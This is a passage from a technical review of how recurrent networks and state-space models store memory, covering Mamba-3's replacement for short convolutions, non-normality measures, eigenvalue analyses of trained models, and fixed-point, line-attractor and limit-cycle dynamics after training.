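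Most of the convolution's benefit came from a width of 2. A width of 3 improved accuracy only slightly, and the software did not support widths above 4. The main gain therefore comes from access to the previous token, which is all that H3's recall mechanism needs. Each increase of 1 in width requires storing one more number for every query, key and value channel, so *2Mamba2Furious* uses a width of 2.

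A chain that stores one input has the 1-by-1 state matrix 0, which is normal. So most of the benefit comes from a chain too short to be non-normal by itself, and the combined system is non-normal only because of the chain's one-way link into the recurrence. These experiments also cannot show how much of the benefit comes from memory rather than from other effects of the convolution, such as extra parameters or the chance to combine neighbouring tokens before the recurrence.

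### What replaces the convolution in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 has no separate short convolution. Part of its replacement is a new update rule, which its designers call exponential-trapezoidal:

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + β_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

Here B_t x_t is the current token's contribution to the state, and α_t is the decay. The rule adds the previous token's contribution a second time, so the recurrence contains a convolution of width 2. The weights are γ_t = λ_t Δ_t and β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t, where Δ_t is the step size and λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

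This convolution is more limited than the usual kind. If λ, Δ and α are constant, a token enters the state with weight λΔ and has weight Δα^k after k further steps, so λ affects only the current token's weight. When λ varies, each token can also influence how strongly the state retains the one before it. But the convolution acts after B and x from the same token have been multiplied, so it cannot combine one token's key with the next token's value as H3 does. A multilayer network can still do this if an earlier layer passes on information about the previous token.

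The other part of the replacement is a pair of learned constants, or biases, added to B and to the readout vector C. The perplexities below are for models with 440 million parameters:

| Version of Mamba-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard | 15.72 |
| With a short convolution added | 15.85 |
| Without the trapezoidal rule | 15.81 |
| Without the biases | 16.49 |
| Without either | 16.68 |

Adding the convolution does not help the standard model, so a separate chain is not necessary for good language modelling. The biases matter much more than the trapezoidal rule, since removing the rule makes the result only 0.09 worse. That difference is small, given that a separate comparison in *Mamba-3* reports 15.69 for the standard model. The table does not include a version with a short convolution but neither replacement, so it does not show how much of the loss the convolution alone can recover.

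*Mamba-3* suggests that the biases on B and C make the layer behave more like a convolution. The output depends on products of C at the current step and B at earlier steps. When both have a bias, each product includes a constant that is the same for every pair of tokens, which adds a decaying average of past inputs to the output. This is mathematically a convolution, but its memory is a leaky integrator, not a chain. The constant also doesn't fully explain the improvement, since it appears only when both B and C have a bias, and a bias on C alone gives about two-thirds of the gain.

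The starting value of the biases also matters more than training them. Biases fixed at 1 gave a perplexity of 15.80, while trainable biases that started at 0 gave 16.57, slightly worse than having no biases. As with the chain initializations, gradient descent did not produce a useful structure that it could easily have preserved if the structure had been there at the start.

At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 had a perplexity of 10.35, compared with 10.45 for Gated DeltaNet and 10.47 for Mamba-2. Rochau also found that Mamba-3 had a lower loss than Mamba and Mamba-2 at about 500 million parameters, with one training run each. Mamba-3 did worse than Gated DeltaNet at extracting facts from documents, scoring 28.5% against 32.7% on one test and 23.4% against 28.3% on another. Losing the direct link between neighbouring keys and values could contribute to this, but the two models also update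 their states differently, and no one has tested whether a short convolution would close the gap.

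## Weights and eigenvalues after training

Several groups have examined trained recurrent matrices to determine whether a network acquired a chain during training or kept one it started with, which benchmark scores do not show. Some of their measures can indicate chain-like structure where there is none.

### Normal networks become non-normal

Orhan and Pitkow calculated the Henrici index of trained networks whose recurrent matrices had started as a multiple of the identity or of a random orthogonal matrix. Both kinds of matrix are normal, so the index started at zero. The table gives the means and standard errors for the networks that learned their task.

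| Task | Units | Identity start | Orthogonal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition-750 | 100 | 2.33 ± 1.02 | 2.74 ± 0.07 |
| Permuted digits | 25 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 2.72 ± 0.08 |

There are no values for copy-500, because no network with a normal start learned it.

The index grows with network size, from 4.90 for a 25-unit chain with weights of 1 to 9.95 for a 100-unit chain with the same weights. The orthogonal networks therefore reached about a quarter of the chain's value on addition and slightly more than half on the digits.

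Every successful network had become non-normal, but almost any training would have this effect. The gradient for the recurrent matrix is a sum of products of error signals and earlier states, and adding such a sum to a normal matrix almost always makes it non-normal. Random changes to the weights do the same. If we add independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ to all the weights of an N-unit identity network, the index rises to about Nσ/√2. With 100 units, σ = 0.033 is enough to reach 2.33.

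A useful control would therefore compare the changes made by training with random changes of the same size. This is easy for networks that started from a multiple of the identity. Subtracting the starting matrix shifts the eigenvalues but leaves the one-way links alone, so the trained matrix and the change made by training have the same index. Dividing this index by the Frobenius norm of the change would give 0 for a symmetric change, about 0.71 for a random change and 1 for a purely one-way change. Orhan and Pitkow do not report this comparison.

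Some recurrent matrices stay close to normal during training. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, trained tanh networks with 50 units to combine input pulses by logical rules such as AND and XOR, or to store one bit. All the trained matrices were at least slightly non-normal, but those that started orthogonal remained approximately normal. Training changed the standard deviation of the weights by less than 0.5%, so these tasks may have needed only small adjustments.

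Random starting matrices, by contrast, are already strongly non-normal. Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, trained networks from random starts and used another index, the norm of W W† − W† W divided by the norm of W². Their plain recurrent networks scored between 1.6 and 2.3, and some matrices inside gated networks scored as high as 6. The paper reports no values from before training. An untrained matrix of independent Gaussian weights scores about 1.3 or 1.4, depending on the matrix norm, so much of the non-normality in the plain networks could have been present before training.

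### Ordering units by their peaks

The Henrici index does not distinguish a chain from any other one-way structure. To look for chains specifically, Orhan and Pitkow used a method that Rajan, Harvey and Tank had proposed in neuroscience in 2016:

1. Send one pulse into the network and let it run for 100 steps without further input.
2. Renumber the units in the order in which their activity peaks, breaking ties at random.
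3. For each difference i − j, average the weights W_ij from unit j to unit i.

A positive difference means the weight runs from an earlier-peaking unit to a later-peaking one. For a chain with weights of 1, the average is 1 at a difference of 1 and zero everywhere else.

The trained networks had a broader bump that peaked at a positive difference. Forward weights were on average stronger than backward ones. Orhan and Pitkow found this on both the addition and permuted-digits tasks, with identity and orthogonal initializations, and concluded that training had created hidden chain-like structures.

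However, the untrained orthogonal networks already had a weaker bump, even with no built-in chain. Sorting units by peak time can itself produce a bump. A unit tends to peak just after the units that excite it, so the sorting places many positive weights in the forward direction.

Suppose a network has 100 linear units and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Its state vector has length 1, unit j has the value 0.2, and unit i has the value 0.2 one step later. Given these values, the expected weight from j to i is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of zero. Choosing pairs of units by when they are active thus makes the forward weights look stronger, even in a matrix with no structure.

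The bump was much larger after training, so the bias in the untrained networks does not explain all of it. But the bias can also grow during training. In an untrained identity network, all units peak at the same time and their order is random, which hides any bias. Random changes to the weights would separate the peaks and could create a bump. The control suggested for the Henrici index would also test this.

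Even a real bump would not be evidence of non-normality, because a 100-unit ring, whose matrix is normal, gives the same result as a chain except at a difference of −99, where the ring's closing link appears.

Orhan and Pitkow did not publish this analysis for the networks that started as chains. The N-step limit implies that the networks that succeeded on copy-500 acquired loops, but most of the original chain could have survived alongside them.

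### Inside the LSTM

An LSTM has four recurrent matrices. Three feed the sigmoid gates that determine how much the network writes, keeps and outputs, and the fourth feeds the tanh function that computes the new content. Orhan and Pitkow applied their method to LSTMs initialized with orthogonal matrices and trained on language modeling. The tanh matrix had a chain-like bump. In the three sigmoid matrices, the average weight instead rose more or less steadily with the difference in peak order, which they interpret as a sign that individual units stay active for longer.

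Sorting bias may contribute to this contrast. The tanh matrix directly determines the values the network writes, so ordering units by their peaks probably biases the pattern seen in its weights more than in the gate weights.

A better test is to build the observed structure into new networks. Orhan and Pitkow did this with a mixed initialization, which puts a chain in the tanh matrix and steadily rising weights in the other three. Compared with an orthogonal initialization, it lowered the loss from 1.230 to 1.227 bits per character on the Penn Treebank and from 1.583 to 1.577 on enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text. In whole-word prediction, the loss rose from 5.937 to 5.944. The structure may therefore help slightly with predicting characters, but the differences are tiny and each result comes from only three runs.

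### What the nnRNN learned

The nnRNN stores its recurrent matrix in Schur form, so its one-way links are visible without any sorting. Kerg and colleagues compared the trained matrices for three tasks:

| Task | Units | One-way links, T | Rotation angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 128 | almost none | evenly spread |
| Permuted digits | 512 | weak | nearly evenly spread |
| Penn Treebank | 1,024 | strong, with a band next to the diagonal | clustered |

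On the copy task, T was zero when training began, and gradient descent did not build one-way links. Kerg and colleagues write that the network learned to eliminate non-normal dynamics, but it had none at the start. The penalty on T is unlikely to have prevented the links from forming, since it was a hundred times weaker than on the other two tasks.

After training on the Penn Treebank, Kerg and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the matrix entries along each diagonal. The diagonal just below the main one stood out, and they identified it as a delay line because its entries link each coordinate to the next.

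This average overstates the strength of the chain. In a network of 1,024 units, 512 of the line's 1,023 entries lie inside the rotation blocks. Each of these is γ sin θ plus any learned link within the block. With evenly spread angles, γ = 1 and no one-way links, these entries alone would raise the average along the line to about 0.32. Only the other 511 entries connect one block to the next, and Kerg and colleagues describe the pure delay-line entries as relatively small. The order of the blocks is also arbitrary at the start, so there is no obvious reason for links between neighbouring blocks to grow more than other links in T. Averaging the 511 entries separately would show whether they grew more.

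The mean eigenvalue modulus was close to 1 on the copy task and about 0.958 on the Penn Treebank. At 0.958, a mode decays by half in about 16 steps. Besides its one-way links, the language network therefore had modes that fade over tens of characters, which an open chain lacks.

### Eigenvalues of trained state-space models

Two groups examined how the eigenvalues of state-space models change during training and seem to have reached different results. In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) studied S4 alongside other recurrent and attention-based models. In *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) trained S4D from several sets of starting eigenvalues, and the comparison below uses their results for the standard set.

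| | Rickenbach and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | S4 | S4D |
| Tasks shown | Images, movie reviews, nested lists, associative recall, WikiText-103 | Pathfinder |
| Layers | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| State size | 64 to 512 | 32 complex values |
| Moduli before training | Mostly 0.5 to 1 | Almost 1 |
| Moduli after training | Sharp peak near 1 | Almost 1 |

The starting matrices may account for most of the difference, because S4 starts with fast-decaying modes that training can slow down and S4D does not. In S4D, every continuous-time eigenvalue starts with real part −½, so its discrete-time modulus is e^(−Δ/2). With Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, the moduli range from 0.9995 down to 0.951, which leaves almost no room to increase. S4 starts from LegS, whose eigenvalues at size 64 run from −1 to −64. With Δ = 0.01, their moduli range from 0.99 down to 0.53, much like the range Rickenbach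 and colleagues report.

Factors other than initialization also affect the trained eigenvalues. In Rickenbach and colleagues' experiments, the LRU's eigenvalues also began with moduli close to 1, but the moduli often moved away from 1 during training, especially on images and nested lists.

A small change in modulus can also make a large difference to memory. A mode whose modulus rises from 0.99 to 0.999 holds a value ten times as long, but the two moduli are hard to tell apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The layer's memory may therefore have changed even though Guan and colleagues found nearly constant moduli.

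In S4, by contrast, tiny changes to the LegS matrix can move its eigenvalues a long way while hardly affecting the output. The exact eigenvalues of LegS are real, but Rickenbach and colleagues describe S4's eigenvalues as remaining spread around a circle in the complex plane. Rounding errors could explain this, or the plot may show only the normal part of the matrix. Either way, the movement of S4's eigenvalues is a poor measure of how much its memory changed.

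Guan and colleagues also tested whether training the eigenvalues is worthwhile by keeping them fixed and training only the other weights. The table gives the best accuracy in six runs.

| Starting eigenvalues | Images, trained | Images, fixed | Path-X, trained | Path-X, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 86.4% | 87.3% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| From a random matrix | 82.0% | 73.3% | 87.7% | 82.0% |
| Real, evenly spaced | 78.2% | 68.6% | 82.0% | 66.9% |

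Training the eigenvalues helped considerably when their initial values were poor, but the results were still worse than S4D's. When training started from S4D's eigenvalues, it made the best run slightly worse on these two tasks and about one point better on Pathfinder. Gradient descent can therefore improve a poor linear memory, but starting with a good one works better.

### A short chain changes the other eigenvalues

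Rickenbach and colleagues also rewrote attention as a recurrence in which a single number multiplies the whole state at each step. This number acts as an eigenvalue and can change with the input. When they put a short convolution before each attention layer, values near zero generally became more common, and values near one, which make the state decay slowly, became less common. With the convolution supplying the most recent tokens, the rest of the layer seems to have kept less from step to step.

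With the convolution, one layer was also enough to learn a recall task with 64 pairs in a sequence of 512 tokens. Without it, single-layer softmax attention and Mamba-2 models could not learn the task. In their two-layer versions, the first layer mainly retained information and the second mainly forgot selectively, so the convolution appears to have replaced the first layer. The pattern did not hold for linear attention or for nested lists, where every token matters.

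### What eigenvalues leave out

To justify using eigenvalues as a measure of memory, Rickenbach and colleagues derive a formula for the influence of an old input on the current output. The formula multiplies the input's components along the eigenvectors by the eigenvalues of all the steps in between. They assume that the eigenvectors are orthonormal, which makes the state matrix normal. The assumption holds for diagonal models and for their version of attention, but not for LegS, and nothing in S4's training would make it true.

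Diagonalization also works with non-orthogonal eigenvectors, as long as the matrix has a full set of linearly independent ones, which the open chain does not. But when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, the eigenvalues alone do not determine how much of the signal survives. In the 100-unit chain with a closing weight of 10^−10, all eigenvalues have the same modulus, and its 99th power is about 10^−10, yet a pulse still reaches the last unit at full size after 99 steps.

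Guan and colleagues go further and argue that the eigenvectors of a linear layer can be ignored because the eigenvalues alone determine how well a readout can recover each past input. Without noise or rounding errors, this is true of any layer that has distinct eigenvalues and whose input reaches every mode. But their formula requires inverting a matrix built from powers of the eigenvalues, and that matrix has no inverse for an open chain of several units, so an analysis based only on eigenvalues would miss the clearest example of a chain. Even for S4D, rounding errors made the formula give impossible values, and they had to measure memory by simulation instead.

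The modulus alone is also weak evidence of how a network remembers, since every eigenvalue of both the identity matrix and the ring has modulus 1. Eigenvalues clustered near +1 indicate slow integration, whereas eigenvalues spread around a circle just inside the unit circle are typical of a slightly leaky ring. If S4's trained eigenvalues are spread around such a circle, its slow modes rotate and so do not hold a value in place as a line attractor does.

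In a nonlinear network, the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix are even less informative, because the slopes of f change with the state. Some of Jarne's trained networks had eigenvalues outside the unit circle, which would make the activity of a linear network grow without limit. Because tanh bounds the activity, these networks settled at fixed values or oscillated instead. Jarne also found that networks with quite different eigenvalue distributions had learned the same task.

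## Dynamics after training: sequences, slow modes and cycles

The weights alone do not determine how long a nonlinear network retains information, so researchers also study the dynamics of trained networks. They look for states where the network's activity barely changes, linearize the dynamics around those states, and run the network past the end of the trial.

### Where a network comes to rest

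If one update of the network is h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t), a fixed point is a state h* that does not change without input, so that h* = F(h*, 0). At a slow point, the state changes only slightly. To find both kinds, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, start from states that the network visits during its task and minimise

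q(h) = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N

They accept a state once q falls below 10^−8. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) caution in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* that such a search cannot fully distinguish fixed points from slow points, which the network eventually leaves.

Close to a fixed point, the network is approximately linear. The Jacobian J takes the place of the recurrent matrix, and its entry J_ij is the derivative of unit i's next value with respect to unit j's current one. If a small input changes the state by b, the change after k further steps is J^k b. When J has a full set of eigenvectors, this equals

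Σ λ_a^k (ℓ_a' b) r_a

The left eigenvector ℓ_a determines how much of the input enters mode a, and the right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which the network then stores it. In a normal matrix the two eigenvectors point the same way, but in a non-normal one they can differ widely. Take a two-unit network with this matrix:

```
1  5
0  0
```

Unit 1 is an integrator, and unit 2 feeds it through a one-way link. An input of 1 to unit 2 adds 5 to unit 1 at the next step, and unit 1 keeps that value. The right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0), and the left one is (1, 5). The network has a line attractor and is also non-normal, so finding a line attractor does not rule out non-normal dynamics.

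A search for fixed points or slow points can miss the memory in an open chain. Without input, the chain's only fixed point is the empty state, and a pulse travels down the chain without slowing. The eigenvalues are all zero, so they don't reveal the memory either.

### Running past the trial

Letting the network run without further input separates some of the possibilities:

| Memory | What happens after the trial |
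|---|---|
| Open chain | The contents leave at the end, and the network returns to the same resting state whatever it held |
| Line attractor | The stored value stays |
| Slow points | The state drifts and eventually settles somewhere else |
| Ring or limit cycle | The sequence repeats |

Trained networks rarely match these ideal cases exactly. A ring with weights slightly below one repeats a fading copy, and an approximate line attractor drifts. A chain and a set of slow points can both end at rest, so this test identifies cycles more reliably than it distinguishes a chain from slow modes.

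### Counting words along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of network to classify reviews as positive or negative: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and two simpler gated designs, the GRU and the update-gate network. They used Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from film reviews, and analysed the best network of each kind on each dataset.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. After training, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state, far fewer than before. When they started the network from a randomly chosen state it had visited and removed the input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve aligned with the readout weights. Positive words pushed the state one way along this curve, negative words pushed it the other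 way, and neutral words barely moved it.

The eigenvalues show how long a word's effect lasts. A mode with eigenvalue λ has a time constant of 1/|ln|λ||, the number of words over which it shrinks to about 37% of its initial size. The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so by the end the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's effect and the next two about 17%.

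This task suits an integrator because a running total of positive and negative words is nearly enough to solve it. A classifier that only counts words, and so ignores their order, did about as well as the recurrent networks:

| Data | Word counts | Plain network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 79.7% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

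A chain could also compute the total, but it would need about 175 units for an average review and would keep the order of the words, which matters little for this task. A line attractor needs only one direction of the state. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the extension to N classes, where the attractors form an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, such as a triangle for three classes, and the network keeps N − 1 independent totals instead of one.

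The line attractor is an approximation. Linearizing a single LSTM step produced an error of around 10%, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearized network classified reviews much less accurately. One plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

Some words, such as "not" before "good", do require a short memory for order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a GRU trained on an artificial sentiment task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The network again had a line of slow points with one eigenvalue near 1, along with modes that decayed at rates matching the two modifiers. This resembles the division of labour suggested for language models with short convolutions, except that here decaying modes carry the recent context instead of a chain.

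### Addition and the sudden appearance of slow points

The addition task also needs only a running total, and training again tends to produce slow structures. Haputhanthri and colleagues followed networks of 40 rectified linear units as they learned to add two marked numbers in sequences of 40 steps. In one network, accuracy stayed low for 120 passes through the training data and then rose abruptly. The slow points rearranged within a few passes just before the rise and changed only gradually afterwards.

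Another network took about 2,500 passes to learn the task. A second arm of slow points appeared after about 800 passes, with only a small spike in the loss and no immediate improvement. By the time the network learned the task, the slow points formed a roughly flat surface.

To see the mechanism more clearly, they restricted the recurrent matrix to rank one, which reduces the network's internal dynamics to a single variable. These networks solved the task with an approximate line attractor that covered every possible sum from 0 to 2.

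The 40-unit networks could have solved the addition task with a chain, in which one unit extracts the marked numbers and passes them down the remaining units, and a readout sums their contents. The chain would have been long enough to hold nearly the whole sequence. The trained networks developed slow points instead, which supports the earlier suspicion that success on addition is poor evidence for a chain.

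### Steady and sequential activity

Results are more varied for tasks that require holding a memory through a delay rather than computing a sum. Orhan and Ma (2019) found that trained networks can hold the memory with either steady or sequential activity, depending on the task and on properties of the network, including its initial connectivity. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, looked for the dynamics behind the two patterns. They trained 1,524 networks to compare two stimuli presented one after the other, then stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network keep running without input.

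| Type | Networks | Behaviour after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | Stays where it is |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | Moves to one resting state, whatever the stimulus |
| Limit cycle | 182 | Enters a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 | Rests or repeats, depending on the stimulus |

Steady activity was associated with direct fixed points, while units in the other types became active and inactive during the delay. The indirect type is most like a chain. Units whose activity peaked at similar times were more strongly connected in these networks, a pattern that Ghazizadeh and Ching call a "daisy chain". But they looked at connections in both directions, so this does not show that activity flows through one-way links. Sorting units by peak time can also create part of the pattern, as it did in Orhan and Pitkow's analysis.

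In one indirect network, many eigenvalues at the resting state lay close to the imaginary axis, which indicates slowly decaying modes in a continuous-time system. But an exact chain would also count as an indirect fixed point under the test, because it too ends in a single resting state that does not depend on the stimulus. One therefore cannot tell from this category how many of the 534 networks had chain-like dynamics.

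Networks with direct fixed points still worked when the delay was five times as long as in training. Indirect networks worked up to twice the training delay, then gradually lost the memory. However, they were much more robust to noise added to the first stimulus. In direct networks, such noise could push the state towards the wrong fixed point, and the network then held the wrong memory. Because this noise arrived with the stimulus, the result does not test the Fisher theory, in which new noise enters every unit at every step.

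The starting weights influenced which type emerged. When the initial recurrent connections were weak enough for the untrained network to have a single stable resting state, trained networks tended to use fixed points, direct or indirect. Highly variable feedback weights, which carry the output back into the network, favoured direct fixed points. With less variable feedback weights, only indirect fixed points and limit cycles appeared. The sparsity of the initial connections made no significant difference. None of these networks started as a chain, but the results show that initialization can affect the kind of memory a network ends up with, as well as how quickly it learns.

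### One sequence, two mechanisms

Kurtkaya and colleagues studied how networks learn to delay a response. In their simplest task, the network starts in a given state, must output 0 during a delay, and must then output 1 during a response period. A network whose state stays constant cannot solve this task because the output has to change without any new input.

They began with networks of 100 neurons whose recurrent matrix has rank two. Two variables describe the collective state of such a network, so they could draw its entire flow. Each neuron responds to its own combination of the two variables, so different neurons peak at different times as the state moves along a curve. A plot of all 100 shows activity passing from one neuron to the next.

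This sequence cannot come from an open chain through the 100 neurons, because the matrix of such a chain has rank 99.

Two different flows produced the same sequence during the trial. In one, the state moved along a line of slow points until it crossed the threshold for a response. In the other, it followed a limit cycle. Only the limit cycle repeated the sequence after the trial.

A single network can also switch from a line of slow points to a limit cycle during training. With a delay of 150 milliseconds and a learning rate of 0.01, the line formed early and lowered the loss. It then bent into a curve and, with further training, became a limit cycle. Examining the network only at the end of training would not reveal its earlier solution.

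### Why long delays favour cycles

Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the switch with two toy models, each with a single trainable parameter r. The slow-point model follows

dx/dt = x² + r

from x = 0 and responds when x becomes very large, which happens at time π/(2√r). The smaller r is, the longer the state lingers near zero. The limit-cycle model follows x = sin(2πrt) and responds when x becomes negative, at time 1/(2r).

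A delay T requires r = π²/(4T²) for the slow point and r = 1/(2T) for the cycle. Differentiating the response times at these values shows that an error of δ in r shifts the slow point's response by about 2T³δ/π² and the cycle's by about 2T²δ. Training therefore has to set r more precisely for the slow point than for the cycle once T exceeds π², or about ten of the model's time units.

This sensitivity can make training fail because the loss has a sharp V shape around the correct value of r. The gradient does not shrink as r approaches this value, so an update can overshoot. If r falls too far, the response comes only after the trial has ended. Small changes in r then do not affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

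The largest usable learning rate is the one whose update just reaches this flat region. The toy models give these values:

| Response period | Slow point | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the delay T | 9.1/T⁴ | 0.042/T² |
| Much shorter than T | proportional to 1/T⁵ | proportional to 1/T³ |

Doubling the delay thus lowers the learning-rate limit by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points but only 4 to 8 for cycles. When the delay and response periods are equal, the slow point allows a larger learning rate than the cycle up to a delay of about 15 time units, and a smaller one beyond that. These figures apply to one-parameter models, and larger networks have other ways to solve the task.

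### The large survey

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 networks without the rank restriction, including some on a control task. In the main task, the network receives one of two cues for 30 milliseconds, waits, and responds on the matching output channel for 50 milliseconds. In a variant, it must then return both outputs to zero.

They classified successful networks by running them past the end of the trial and measuring how much their firing rates varied over a window as long as the trial. They called the activity a limit cycle if the standard deviation was at least 0.1, and a slow point otherwise.

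Slow points appeared mainly at short delays, and longer delays favoured limit cycles. In the variant with a period after the response, the successful networks used limit cycles. This makes sense because a cycle returns the output to zero by itself, whereas a network that comes to rest in its response state has to leave it again. A small change to the task can therefore affect which mechanism an experimenter finds.

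The largest usable learning rate fell roughly as the delay to the power −2.4 in the original task and −1.57 in the variant, so doubling the delay reduced it about fivefold and threefold, respectively. The first exponent is within the range predicted for limit cycles, −2 to −3. The second shows a weaker dependence on delay than either toy model predicts. In the control task, which required an immediate response, the length of the response period made little difference, so the difficulty comes mainly from the delay.

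The survey separates networks that keep oscillating from networks that come to rest. An open chain would belong to the second group, because its activity stops changing once the signal has left it. Plots of the flow confirm the slow points in the rank-two networks. In the larger networks, the label "slow point" is based only on this rule, so it could include chain-like solutions. Testing how the response to a small disturbance travels through the network would help to distinguish chain-like solutions from slow points.

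### Variables that move through the state

The studies described so far mostly concern a single stored value or category. Storing a sequence is harder, and training networks to do it can produce a shift register. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) gave networks a series of vectors with entries of −1 and 1. After the input stopped, the networks had to keep producing new vectors, each a fixed linear function of the preceding ones.

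One proposal is that the network divides its state into subspaces, each storing one vector. At every step, each subspace passes its contents to the one before it, and the last subspace receives the newly computed vector. This has the same structure as SpaceTime's companion matrix, with whole vectors in place of single numbers. The subspaces can be spread over all the units, so plots of individual units may not show a sequence.

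In the repeat-copy task, the network must reproduce the input series repeatedly. The new vector is the oldest one, so the first subspace feeds the last and the register forms a ring. With eight vectors of eight entries each, the circuit needs 64 dimensions, and its eigenvalues are the eighth roots of 1, each occurring eight times.

Karuvally and colleagues tested the proposal by comparing the angles of the predicted eigenvalues with those of networks trained on four tasks, using 20 random starts for each setting. For repeat copy with 128 units and no weight penalty, the average error was 0.0005 radians and accuracy was 100%. Angles chosen at random would be about 0.2 radians, on average, from the nearest of the eight predicted angles. In the other settings with high accuracy, the error was at most 0.011 radians, except that networks with 64 units reached 97% accuracy on repeat copy without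 matching the predicted circuit.

Karuvally and colleagues rewrote the trained weights in the coordinates of these subspaces, which revealed the copying links in two sample tasks. This is more direct evidence of a shift than a sorted plot of activity. But the method is sensitive to small errors in the coordinates, and the links sometimes do not appear even when the eigenvalues match.

The results provide little evidence about open chains. The tasks require output that continues without input, which an open chain cannot provide once it has emptied. The method also removes directions whose eigenvalues have modulus below one before identifying the subspaces, which would remove an entire open chain. The eigenvalues also do not show whether the trained matrix is normal. If the subspaces are not perpendicular, a register that is a ring in their coordinates can be non-normal in the coordinates of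 the units.

### Waves gained and waves lost

None of these experiments started from an open chain, so they show which kinds of memory training produces but not whether training preserves an initial chain. Keller and colleagues came closer to testing this when they started networks from different recurrent weights and plotted their activity at several points in training.

| Network | Starting weights | Waves during training |
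|---|---|---|
| Wave RNN | Shift | Present from the start and maintained |
| Wave RNN | Random | Absent at first, then learned |
| Wave RNN | Identity | Never appear |
| Full recurrent matrix | Shift | Strong at first, then slowly lost |

The random wave RNN learned to classify digits more slowly than the one that started with a shift, but it ended up more accurate than the one that started from the identity. In the identity-initialized network with a full matrix, activity formed stationary bumps that lasted for a while and then faded. Sorting the units by peak time did not reveal a wave.

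Gradient descent can thus learn sequential transport even when the initial weights don't produce it. But the wave RNN's architecture makes this much easier, because the whole ring shares three weights and starts to carry a wave if the forward weight becomes larger than the other two. In a full matrix, gradient descent would have to coordinate thousands of separate weights.

The full matrix that lost its waves is the most relevant case for chain initialization, because it suggests that a network may lose its initial shift if training can change every connection. Keller and colleagues also tested a network with local connections but separate weights at each position. Initialized as a shift, it still carried waves after training and classified digits about as accurately as the standard wave RNN. Local connections therefore seem to help preserve the shift, even without identical weights.

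These observations come from plots, with no measure of how much of the shift remained or what replaced the lost waves. The starting matrix was also a ring, so the experiment is about transport rather than the survival of non-normality. The visible wave could disappear because the network had switched to slow modes, or because it had moved the same register into patterns spread over many units, like those Karuvally and colleagues found.

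The 46 chain-initialized networks that solved Orhan and Pitkow's copy-500 task must have acquired loops to do so. Testing them with delays well beyond 500 steps would show whether the stored symbols fade, remain in place or circulate.
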